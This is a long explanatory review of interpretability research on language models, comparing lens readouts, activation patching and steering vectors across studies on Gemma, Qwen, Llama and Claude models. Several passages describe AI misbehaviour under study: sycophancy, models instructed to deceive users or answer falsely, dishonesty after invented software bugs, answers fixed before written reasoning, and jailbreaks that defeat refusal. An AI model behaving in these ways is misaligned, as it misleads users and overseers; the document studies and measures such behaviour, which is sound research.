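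These averages come from the same 50 prompts used to derive the vectors. On new prompts, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report success rates of 20% to 80% for verse, depending on the model, but only 10% to 30% for reducing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The sycophancy experiment also shows how a steering result can fail to support a vector's label. One prompt says that the user loves a haiku, the other says that the user hates it, and both ask for a critique. The vector pushes the model from the first case towards the second, and more critical answers count as less sycophantic. But the model may criticise the poem in the second case because it is agreeing with the user. Steering might then make the model act as though the user disliked the poem, without reducing its tendency to agree. Prompts from users who dislike a good poem would help to separate the two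 explanations. A vector that reduces sycophancy should make the answers to these prompts kinder, while one that represents the user's dislike should make them harsher or leave them unchanged.

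## What happens when one claim is put through all three tests?

The sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" should end with "Austin". A model could produce this answer through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or by first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then finding the capital of Texas. The word "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so telling the two apart requires looking inside the model.

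In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches the answer through an internal representation of "Texas", and that replacing it with "California" made the model answer "Sacramento". In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) followed this example and tested the claim on the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B, using a viewer they had built to read and edit the vector at each layer and position.

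They wrote 46 prompts about U.S. cities and 51 about cities elsewhere, which ask for the capital of the country. The model got 25 of the first group and 30 of the second right. In most of its errors, it gave the halfway answer, such as "Florida" for Tampa, or repeated the city. One would expect an answer like "Florida" from a model that takes the two steps in turn and fails at the second. The tests used only the prompts that the model answered correctly.

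### Reading "Texas"

For the readout, Zahedi and colleagues checked at which layer the right state or country entered a lens's five highest-ranked words. At the position of the city's name, the state was in the top five from a median of layer 7 out of 34 with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), but only from layer 22 with the logit lens. For cities outside the United States, the country appeared from layer 15 with the J-lens and layer 24 with the logit lens. As a control, they looked for a state that belonged to another prompt, such as California on the Dallas prompt. On the U.S. prompts, this control state never entered either lens's top five at the city's position.

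On the Dallas prompt, "Texas" was in the J-lens's top five from layer 6, but "Dallas" remained the top word until layer 27. A chart showing only the top word at each layer would have left out "Texas" for more than 20 layers.

"Texas" is also readable at the last position, where the model produces its answer. It enters the J-lens's top five there at layer 23, and "Austin" follows at layer 26. Across all the U.S. prompts, the state appeared before the capital at this position in 92% of cases, which is consistent with the model working in two steps. For cities outside the U.S., the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases. Zahedi and colleagues say that a memorised shortcut from city to capital would produce this pattern.

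### Copying whole vectors

For the patch, they ran the same prompt about another city, such as Oakland, and copied one vector at a time from that run into the Dallas run. At every layer up to 24, copying the vector at the city's position changed the answer, and copying the one at the last position had no effect. From layer 25 on, the reverse was true. So in these prompts, attention has carried the information that determines the answer to the last position by layer 25.

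The layer where the handoff happens depends on the prompt. When the same model was given five examples of countries with their capitals and then "Russia", copying in the vector for "Japan" changed the answer to "Tokyo" at layers up to 21, but the answer remained "Moscow" when the vector was copied in at layer 22 or later.

These patches locate the difference between Dallas and Oakland, but they don't identify which part of it the model uses. The copied vector contains the city's name, its state, and anything else the model has added about the city, so the result would be the same if the model mapped Dallas directly to Austin.

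### Swapping "Texas" for "California"

The third edit changes only the part of the vector that a lens associates with the state's name. If x is the vector, u is the unit direction for the old word, w is the unit direction for the new one, and s is a chosen strength, the swap is

new x = x − (x · u) u + s |x · u| w

The first subtraction removes the old word's direction, u, from the vector x. The last term adds the new word's direction, w, at s times the amount removed. Suppose u is (1, 0, 0), w is (0, 1, 0), and x is (0.5, 0, 3), where the third coordinate stands for everything else in the vector. With s = 4, the swap gives (0, 2, 3).

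This edit combines features of patching and steering. Its size depends on what the vector already contains, as with a patch along a direction, but its new content comes from a lens rather than a second run.

Zahedi and colleagues tested 40 pairs of places in each group with a strength of 4. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the model answered with the new place's capital:

| Edit | U.S. cities | Other cities |
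|---|---|---|
| State or country swapped at the city's position, J-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| The same swap with logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| City's own name swapped | 65% | 85% |
| Random direction, change of the same size | 0% | 0% |
| State or country swapped at the last position, J-lens directions | at most 8% | at most 22% |

The J-lens swap at the city's position worked best at layer 21 for U.S. cities and layer 18 for the others. On the Dallas prompt at layer 21, it changed the answer from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%).

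The random edits rule out only the possibility that any disturbance of this size would change the answer. Swapping the city's name is a stricter test, because a model that went straight from the city to the capital should respond at least as strongly to a new city as to a new state. The model responded less to the new city. The edit at strength 4 adds much more "California" than there was "Texas", so it could have worked by pushing the vector outside its usual range. But copying the whole vector from the Oakland run, which the model produced without any edit, changed the answer about as often. Together, these results are good evidence that the model uses the state at the city's position to find the capital.

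For cities outside the United States, swapping the country at the city's position redirected the answer in 98% of pairs. This also corrects the impression from the readout, where the order in which words appeared at the last position suggested that the model took a shortcut past the country. The model may also have such a shortcut, but it was too weak to preserve the old answer in those pairs.

The last position is harder to interpret. "Texas" is readable there too, but swapping it almost never produced the new capital. On the Dallas prompt, the swap made the model answer "California" instead. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of the state at the city's position, not the one at the end. A map of lens readings would therefore be misleading, because it shows "Texas" at both positions.

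The failed swap supports a slightly narrower conclusion, that the J-lens direction for "Texas" does not determine the capital at the last position. J-lens directions are poor tools for editing that position in general. Copying the whole vector there does change the answer from layer 25 on, so something in the vector matters. It could be the capital, in a form that the lens does not yet pick up, or the state, encoded along a direction other than the J-lens's.

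### Two directions for one word

Each lens gives its own direction for a word. The logit lens uses the word's column in the unembedding matrix, and the J-lens multiplies that column by the transpose of its averaged Jacobian. The result is the direction in which a small change at layer l most raises the word's score later, on average. In Gemma-3-4B, the two lenses' directions are nearly perpendicular in the early layers and more similar in later ones. Their cosine similarity, averaged over 203 words, is 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33.

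Zahedi and colleagues compared the two directions on four tasks, with five examples in each prompt. One edit was a push, which adds a word's direction to the last position at the full length of the vector there, to make the model output that word. The other was a swap at the position of the word in question, such as "France" for "Japan", this time with a strength of 2. They counted a push as working from the first layer at which it succeeded for at least 90% of items:

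| Task | Logit-lens push works from | J-lens push works from | Success of J-lens swap | Success of copying the whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | layer 7 | layer 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | layer 6 | layer 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | layer 7 | layer 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | layer 8 | layer 27 | 1% | 88% |

On the first two tasks, a swap with logit-lens directions succeeded for only 2% and 16% of pairs at the layers where the J-lens swap worked best.

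The unembedding responds to a logit-lens direction, and when someone adds that direction at the last position, the residual connections carry it almost unchanged to the output. Later layers usually turn a J-lens direction into the word, so it works as an input to further steps. Few such steps remain at the last position, and adding the J-lens direction there fails until the top layers, where the two directions become similar. A researcher who tried only one lens could conclude that a position doesn't matter, when in fact the direction was wrong for that edit.

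In the antonym and translation tasks, the J-lens swap almost never worked, but copying the whole vector worked in at least 80% of cases. A failed swap can therefore miss information that the model uses. At layer 4, the J-lens ranks a word from these tasks only about 200th at the word's own position, whereas it ranks a country's name first or second from layer 1 on. Words with more dictionary senses tend to rank worse. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging over many contexts preserves a word's consistent effects, and that a word like "flat", with 24 senses, has few of these until the context settles which sense applies.

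"Comfortable" first enters the J-lens's top five at layer 23, after the handoff, when it may be too late to edit. No swap of that word changed the answer. "Undue" appears in the J-lens's readout at layer 18, and swapping it for "rural" at layers 18 to 20 made the model answer "urban". This was the only one of 100 antonym pairs for which a J-lens swap succeeded.

All these figures come from one 4-billion-parameter model, except for a pilot on a 1-billion-parameter version, where the J-lens swap of countries succeeded 90% of the time and the logit-lens swap 23%. Each task had a single prompt format, every key word had to be a single token, and each condition had 25 to 100 items. The 40 U.S. pairs draw on the same 25 prompts, and the 95% interval for the 92% figure runs from 82% to 100%. The gap between 92% and 8% is far too large to be due to chance, even with samples this small, but it is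 still unknown how often other models handle such questions in this way.

### Answers that appear before the reasoning

Zahedi and colleagues used only a readout to test another claim, that a chat model reasoning step by step may already have worked out the answer before it writes the first step. They asked Gemma to think step by step and name the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House is. The J-lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 25, long before the model wrote "Australia".

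They repeated this with 400 questions of four types, of which the model answered 258 correctly. An answer counted as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer and any position before the reasoning began. Since this gives a word many chances, they applied the same rule to a plausible wrong answer:

| Type of question | Right answer, logit lens | Right answer, J-lens | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
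| One fact | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Two linked facts | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Deduction or tracking changes | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Putting objects in order | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

For the first three types, the gap between right and wrong answers is large enough to show that the states often contain the answer before the model writes any reasoning. In the ordering puzzles, the model seems to reach the answer only while writing.

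No edit tested whether the model uses these early answers. It might carry the answer forward and write steps that lead to it, or it might work the answer out again from the steps. A readable value may have little effect on the output. In the Dallas case, "Texas" was readable at the last position, but swapping it there hardly ever changed the capital. To test whether the early answers are used, Zahedi and colleagues propose swapping the answer at the question's positions and checking whether the written reasoning changes, or only the final answer.

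A readout taken in the middle of the reasoning can reflect the candidate the model is about to name rather than its final answer. Models often mention several candidates before settling on one, and just before the model names a candidate, the state must contain the information needed to write that name. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained one set of probes to predict the next candidate mentioned and another to predict the final answer, using the same states. The states came from artificial puzzles with several candidates, just before the model first named a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probes predicted the next mention correctly 97% of the time (chance is 23%) and the final answer 22% of the time (chance is 19%).

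The order reversed on multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-8B, where probes beat a baseline by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer but by only 23 points when predicting the next mention. The two experiments differ in model, task, positions and type of probe, so Han and colleagues cannot say which difference caused the reversal.

They then edited Qwen3.5-4B's residual stream as it worked on the puzzles. They copied the whole layer-20 state from just before the model mentioned one candidate to a point in the same run where it was about to mention another. The model then named the candidate from the copied state in 70.0% of 397 cases, compared with 8.6% when the state came from a random position in the run. When the state came from another mention of the original candidate, the model still named that candidate 98% of the time, so the effect depends on which candidate the model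 was about to name where the state was copied from. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases after the swap, compared with 0.3% without one.

Han and colleagues warn against reading this as a clean separation between the model's next word and its final answer. They designed the experiment after an earlier one had failed, and they set no threshold in advance for how small an effect on the final answer would count as none. They add that a whole state taken just before a word must contain what later layers need to produce that word, so the 70% is close to what one would expect anyway. The edit also changed only one position in a long text, so the model could still use the puzzle and its earlier steps.

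In the earlier experiment, Han and colleagues tried to steer along the probe's own preferences. As a check, they first steered at the place where the model writes its answer, which should have changed the answer if the method worked. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the steering for or against the claim.

### Swaps in the Claude models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens in July 2026, tests the same kind of claim on much larger models. Its swap exchanges the amounts of two words:

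new x = x + (c_old − c_new) (v_new − v_old)

Here v_old and v_new are the J-lens vectors for the two words, and c_old and c_new are the coefficients that together best fit x. Fitting them jointly matters when the vectors overlap. If the unit directions for "Texas" and "California" had a cosine similarity of 0.3, the MicroLens swap at strength 4 would make the "Texas" component 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 times its original size, because adding "California" also adds some of the "Texas" direction back.

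Gurnee and colleagues usually make the exchange at every position and over a range of layers. This tests whether the model uses a concept anywhere in the prompt. Unlike the edits on Gemma, it can't distinguish the position where the model uses the concept from positions where the concept is only readable.

One prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, each with one unspoken intermediate step, swaps like this put the new answer first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

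A swap like this could succeed without any intermediate step if the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8". Swapping the answers directly should then work at the same depth as swapping the animals. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number.

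Anthropic published three invited commentaries as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, calls the swaps of intermediate steps compelling. He considered whether "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness, to which the model adds a direction for capital cities, but he thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely in the Claude models.

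Nanda's own replication, with two colleagues on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, was less clear. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect on questions with two facts, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. He suspects that their questions were too easy and included pairs that really are simply related, like France and Paris. They reproduced the results on prompts that mix languages, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. He attributes the failures to possible mistakes on their side or to the weaker model.

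In the Dallas case, Zahedi and colleagues don't report swapping "Austin" for "Sacramento" at the city's position, so they can't make the comparison that counts against a shared direction. Their failed swap at the last position is also a little evidence against one. If the direction for "California" contained much of "Sacramento", adding it there should have favoured "Sacramento", but the model answered "California".

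### How much of the effect the J-lens captures

Gurnee and colleagues also asked whether J-lens vectors are special or whether any direction for the same concept would do. For each intermediate concept, they computed a mean difference, the average state on prompts that imply the concept minus the average over all the concepts. They then split it into the best combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance. They swapped each part separately on 90 prompts:

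| What they swapped | Trials in which the new answer came first |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| Part of the mean difference made of J-lens vectors | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens amounts held at their original values | 6% |

The small part has most of the effect, and most of the remainder's effect seems to come from later layers turning it back into J-lens directions. The comparison is still not quite neutral, because the J-lens finds its vectors by their effect on the output. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, make a similar point about a related result. They would expect such a method to find unusually influential directions even if each worked in a different way. They accept that the evidence strongly supports a privileged set of representations that the model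 can report and reason with. They find the evidence that these form one connected system suggestive but inconclusive.

A J-lens vector can also be readable but unused for a particular task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named, and swapped the vector for the language's name with that of another language in the states at the question. After a swap to French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally readable in both kinds of task, so the lens alone could not have shown which kind depended on the vector.

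Another experiment tested whether the same vector would work across many different questions. It swapped one country for another, for instance, in prompts about its capital, language and continent, and did the same with months, animals and numbers. The swap ranked the correct new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Failures were more common where the original word was only weakly present in the states. In those cases, the model may compute the answer in some other way, or represent the concept along a direction that doesn't correspond to any single token.

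### Removing J-lens directions

Swaps test one concept at a time. To test the whole set, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next words, so that the ablation would affect intermediate steps and not just prevent the model from saying its answer. On the questions with one unspoken step, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the ablation covered the widest range of layers. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Performance on summaries, translation and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, as expected if written steps can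 replace the ones it otherwise keeps in its states.

They also used ablation to trace the effect of further training. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when a question interrupted its work, then tested it without any such question. On tasks where an earlier step had invented a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words such as "honest" and "ethical" raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. On a second test, with instructions to deceive a user, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 directions raised it only to 0.23. The same removal also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the increase did not depend on the training.

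Nanda doubts some ablations because a J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses. Ablating it removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the edit to compensate also adds more of the vector's error. He is more sceptical of experiments in which the model writes long answers, because an edit may only change how likely the model is to write a particular word, which then influences the rest of the answer. He found the reflection training impressive but thinks other theories could also have motivated it, so he counts it as little evidence for the main claims.

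The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed the theory behind the paper's title. It holds that information becomes conscious in humans when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They accept several parallels with the model, including that it can report these contents and use them flexibly. But they thought the first draft lacked evidence of a sudden, all-or-nothing entry into this workspace, which they regard as a signature of conscious access in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model mixtures of two countries' embeddings. In early layers the states followed the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network they lay close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache take this result and a test with two simultaneous tasks as signs of limited capacity, but think it is unclear whether the limits resemble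 those in humans.

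## In what sense is each claim stronger than the one before?

Researchers often rank the three tests from weakest to strongest, holding that a readout shows that information is present, a patch shows that the model uses it, and a steering vector shows that someone can control the model through it. Whether each result implies the earlier ones depends on the exact claim drawn from each test.

### Three claims

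All three claims are about the state at one layer and one token position. Let Z be a property of the input, such as whether a review is positive. The extraction claim is that a readout fixed in advance predicts Z from the state on new examples of the kind tested. The swap claim is that replacing the state, or a chosen part of it, with its counterpart from a run with a different value of Z changes the output to the one a hypothesis predicted. The steering claim is that adding one fixed vector to the state changes behaviour as intended on prompts not used to make the vector.

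Two small models show that one claim rarely implies another. The first is the three-coordinate model, which outputs 2a + 4c. The second has a state of two numbers, m and t, each either 1 or −1, and outputs their product m · t, the rule that gave the colour of an Othello disc.

| Part of the state | Does a linear probe read the output's sign? | Does a swap between natural states flip it? | Does a push flip it? |
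|---|---|---|---|
| First model, a | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First model, b | Yes | No | No |
| First model, c | No, c is always 0 | No | Yes |
| Second model, whole state | In at most 3 of 4 cases | Yes | Not with the mean difference, which is zero |

Coordinate b shows that extraction implies neither of the other claims, and c shows that steering implies neither of the others. In the second model every swap works, but the states with output 1, which are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have the same average as the states with output −1. The usual steering vector, the difference between these averages, is therefore zero. Adding (3, 3) makes all four outputs positive, but no input produces the resulting states.

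Patching results do imply that the state carries Z if every swap gives the predicted output and the prediction depends on Z. This is because inserting the state into a fixed run and looking at the output is itself a readout. That readout uses all the later layers, so a linear probe or a lens may still fail to recover Z from the same state.

### The case for the usual order

There is a good argument for the ranking that doesn't depend on these implications. A readout changes nothing in the model, so unlike a patch it cannot separate a from b. But a patch needs a matched source run, so a test with 100 pairs of prompts makes 100 different edits, each suited to its own pair. A steering vector must produce the same effect with one edit, on prompts that may differ in both length and wording. It is therefore less likely to pass the test by luck, and researchers can reuse a vector that passes.

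### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of modern causal inference, sorts questions into three levels. The first is about what goes together (association), the second is about what happens when someone changes something (intervention), and the third is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different (counterfactuals). Evidence at one level is not enough by itself to answer a question at a higher one.

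Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to a model's refusal of harmful requests. With x for the state and x̃ for a value that the researcher puts in its place, the first two questions concern

association: P( refusal | x )

intervention: P( refusal | do(x := x̃) )

The do(…) means that someone sets the state from outside instead of observing one that arose by itself. A probe that predicts refusal shows that refusal is decodable from this layer. An edit that changes how often the model refuses shows that intervening at that layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will still work on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

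Patching sets x̃ to a state from the source run, and steering sets it to x + α · v. Both are interventions, so the usual order moves up only one step on Pearl's scale, from reading to editing.

Patching and steering differ in the kind of value they insert. Patching a whole state inserts a value the model produced itself, so the result is evidence about how the model works without intervention. This is less true of patches along a single direction, as the subspace illusion showed. Steering has no such link to states the model produces itself, as c shows. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat a vector that reliably shifts behaviour as evidence of a way to control the model. Before saying that the model represents the concept, they would want evidence that the vector transfers to other kinds of text, has specific effects, and ideally combines as expected with interventions on other parts of the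 computation.

In their example, a jailbreak succeeded on a single prompt, and the counterfactual question is which change to the state would have made the model refuse. A doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with an edit, which settles the question for any fully specified edit. A claim such as "without this head, the model would have answered wrongly" is not fully specified, because the result depends on what replaces the head's output and on whether later layers are allowed to respond. Joshi and colleagues say that such claims need a model of what stays fixed, and they list when patching gives the counterfactual answer as an open question.

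Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind each. About half of the claims can be read as saying more than the method supports. This figure depends on how one reads ordinary verbs, since the scheme counts "encodes" as a counterfactual claim. They accept that such wording may only be a convention of the field.

Each claim is therefore stronger than the one before only in two limited senses. First, patching and steering can both show that a change to the residual stream affects the model's output, which a readout can't. Second, steering has to work more broadly than patching, since one vector must work on many prompts, although it can depart further from what the model normally does. A steering success is the stronger result for someone who wants to control a model, but a successful swap of natural states is usually more useful for finding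 out how the model arrived at an answer.

### Directions that read well and steer badly

Trained models also contain cases like coordinate b. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Gemma 2-2B questions about 50 invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated the two groups on questions it hadn't been trained on (AUROC 1.000). The model still made up answers about invented things roughly 70% of the time. The mean difference between the groups was an equally good detector, but adding it to the stream made the model refuse less often.

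They built a refusal direction from the unembedding matrix by averaging the columns for words that open a refusal and subtracting the average for words that open an ordinary answer. Its cosine similarity was −0.06 with the mean difference and 0.12 with a second detection direction, also built from the vocabulary. Two random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

For output format, the same direction could be used both to detect the behaviour and to steer it. When asked for JSON, a data format, the model always wrapped it in code-block marks. The column for an opening brace minus the column for the code-block mark gave a direction that separated wrapped from clean output. Adding this direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the marks every time, which none of 100 random directions did. But a second direction, computed from the model's states on wrapped and clean output,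 was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked. A low similarity between a detector and a steering vector therefore doesn't predict that a behaviour is hard to steer, as Galeone and colleagues conclude.

They also report a partial remedy, which is to rotate their vocabulary-based detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and steer with the result. On new questions, this raised refusals from 40% without steering to 73% for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. The rotation itself may have contributed little, because in an earlier trial on 20 invented names, the unrotated direction led to 85% refusals and the rotated one to 90%, a difference of one question.

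*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) starts from a finding in behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a paper loss, which is still open, than after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett computed the mean difference in activations between settled and open outcomes at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, using 756 matched pairs of prompts. This difference separated the two kinds of outcome on new prompts, including some that another language model had written. They then added the difference at five strengths while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 francs on 648 prompts. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs, whether they pushed towards "settled" or "open".

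This null result is less informative than it looks. To check whether the direction could influence anything, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each scenario as settled or open. Steering one way along the direction raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12%, but the model's labels were hardly better than chance even without steering. The steering may also have been too weak. Its strength went up to 150, while Sadeghi and Becker measured states of length 40,000 in the larger Gemma-3-12B. If the 4B model's states are about as long, the strongest push was less than half a percent of the state's length.

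A comparison of unedited runs is better evidence that the model doesn't use the distinction here. Within matched pairs, the distance between two prompts along the direction barely correlated with the difference between their wagers (a correlation of 0.07).

### A probe's direction and the features within it

Even when a probe's direction affects the model's output, the features most closely aligned with it may not be the ones responsible. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer wrongly when judging factual statements as true or false. At layer 20, a direction from earlier work by Bürger and colleagues separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

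Tiwari and colleagues split the states into the features of a sparse autoencoder. They ranked all 16,384 features once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's, and once by how much a small change in the feature would affect the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists, though that is far more than expected by chance. They then removed groups of features from the state and counted how many answers switched between true and false. Removing features on both lists switched up to 27% of answers, removing features on the probe's list alone switched 6%, and removing random features switched 1%. However, removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own score about five times as much as removing those on both lists.

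The 27% comes from a large set of 54 features. In five repetitions with 23 features, the three figures were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%. On statements not used in the ranking, the shared features switched 12.2% of answers and the probe-only ones 8.5%. The ordering is the same, but the gap is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

The title is also stronger than the result, because removing the probe's whole direction switched 18.1% of answers. The alignment ranking did badly because it ignored how strongly each feature is typically active. A feature with alignment 0.9 and typical strength 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with alignment 0.3 and strength 2 adds 0.6. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features using both alignment and strength, removing them switched 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features.

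Controlling the model's answer did not mean controlling its honesty. In one test, 86 of 90 switches went from true to false, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

### Which comes first in training

The usual order would at least describe how models develop if they first came to hold information and only later came to use it. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this on six sizes of the Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints and on four kinds of simple task. At every size, probes for the target variable had an AUROC of at least 0.99 by step 1,000 of 143,000. The models' own answers improved much later. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

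Xun then added the probe's direction to the stream. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, the answer score changed no more than random directions would explain. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, the answers got worse. In the fifth, the largest model at step 8,000, the answers improved, but the improvement had vanished by the next checkpoint. With 48 comparisons at this threshold, about two would stand out by chance.

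These results are good evidence that a direction can be excellent for reading and useless for steering throughout training, but weaker evidence that models learn to represent something before they learn to use it. The study includes no untrained model, so the variable may have been readable before any training, for instance because it was visible in the prompt. In the two largest models, the measurement noise was greater than the largest effect in the study. Xun also reports that readability came first in 11 of 11 cases, but those 11, out of 192 in total, are by definition cases whose milestones occurred in the expected order. Both of Xun's preregistered hypotheses were indeterminate, and a replication on two OLMo-2 models counted as weak under the preset rules.

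### Steering where a lens finds nothing

Steering can also work where a readout fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports on function vectors in six models and on 12 tasks. Function vectors are sums of attention-head outputs that can stand in for examples in a prompt. They often made a model give the right answer when the logit lens could not find that answer at any layer. Tuned-lens-style corrections resolved only 1 of 14 such cases. A small non-linear probe, checked with Hewitt and Liang's random-label control, resolved 5 of 10.

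*Steerable but Not Decodable* concludes that in some of the remaining cases the information is truly absent, but a failed readout cannot show that. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output, so if the right answer is missing there, the model did not give it in those runs. They were presumably runs without the vector. A simpler possible explanation is that the vector supplies the instruction "give the antonym", and later layers compute the word from it. If so, the answer was the wrong thing to look for in the unsteered states. Either way, the paper is right that a lens is a poor way to check whether a steering vector will work.

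### How much does a failed steering attempt count?

Steering can fail even when the model uses the information, because the vector, strength, layer or timing was wrong. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) adds another reason. In its tests on 24 families of concepts, steering with a mean difference worked when the concept was linearly readable through the model's own output matrix, but failed when only a non-linear probe could find it. The paper also claims that no steering method can work where even the non-linear probe finds nothing. This may be a good rule of thumb, but pushing coordinate c, which never varies, is an exception.

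*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) gives the clearest example of a null result that would mislead. The experiments concern medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu tried 29 ways of steering with fixed vectors on 1,273 questions, and accuracy hardly changed. The same code could steer refusals, so the implementation did not cause the null result.

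The model seems to depend on something along the probe's direction. When Liu erased that direction from the states, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, while ten random erasures raised it by an average of 0.3 points. But the model may not depend on the signal for this particular error, because about 88% of the direction coincides with a general difference between right and wrong answers.

Timing may also explain why steering failed. At the end of the question, before any reasoning, the probe was right only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The signal becomes readable as the model writes, perhaps too late for a correction. The signal was still useful for deciding when to withhold an answer. A related probe, trained to predict whether an answer was correct, had a modest AUROC of 0.61 on new questions, but this was better than five standard measures of uncertainty.

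Some made-up numbers show how much a null result should change one's mind. Suppose that before the experiment, the chance that the model uses the information is 50%. If it does, steering along a probe's direction might still fail 60% of the time, and if it doesn't, steering fails 95% of the time. After a failure, the chance of use is

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 39%

If the method would miss a used direction only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives about 10%. A null result is therefore weak evidence until the researcher has shown that the method works on a comparable property, at the same layer and at strengths that suit the length of the states. If swapping natural values also fails, that adds stronger evidence, because a swap does not depend on having found the right vector. Xun similarly argues that the nulls in *Lagged Coupling* are evidence against the assumption that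 a good reading direction is a good writing direction, but do not settle whether another method would steer the model.

### Three favourable results and three failed controls

Positive results need the same care, even when several agree. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asked whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a certain option, which was always wrong. In three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this sentence raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The explanations mentioned the expert in at most 6.4% of cases. A model could still use the cue to compute an explanation that doesn't mention the expert, so Eftekharizadeh also examined the models' internal computations.

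Three common kinds of evidence seemed to support use of the cue. Each then faced a control that kept the procedure as similar as possible but removed what was specific to the cue:

| Evidence | Favourable result | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry the cue's effect | 2.4 times the effect of matched random components | The same ratio on separate questions, with a preset minimum of 2.0 | 1.85 |
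| States from the answering run affect the explanation | Patching them in moved the prediction by 0.194 | States from a run with a different cue | 0.189 |
| A direction predicts the cue and affects the explanation | R² of at least 0.94 in all three models | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels | 61–76% of the effect, in the model with the largest one |

In the second row, patching in almost any state of this kind changes the explanation by about the same amount, whichever cue the state came from. The third row shows why the choice of control matters. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the cue's direction had a clearly larger effect than erasing a random direction with the same typical geometry, so a researcher who used only that more common control would have accepted the result.

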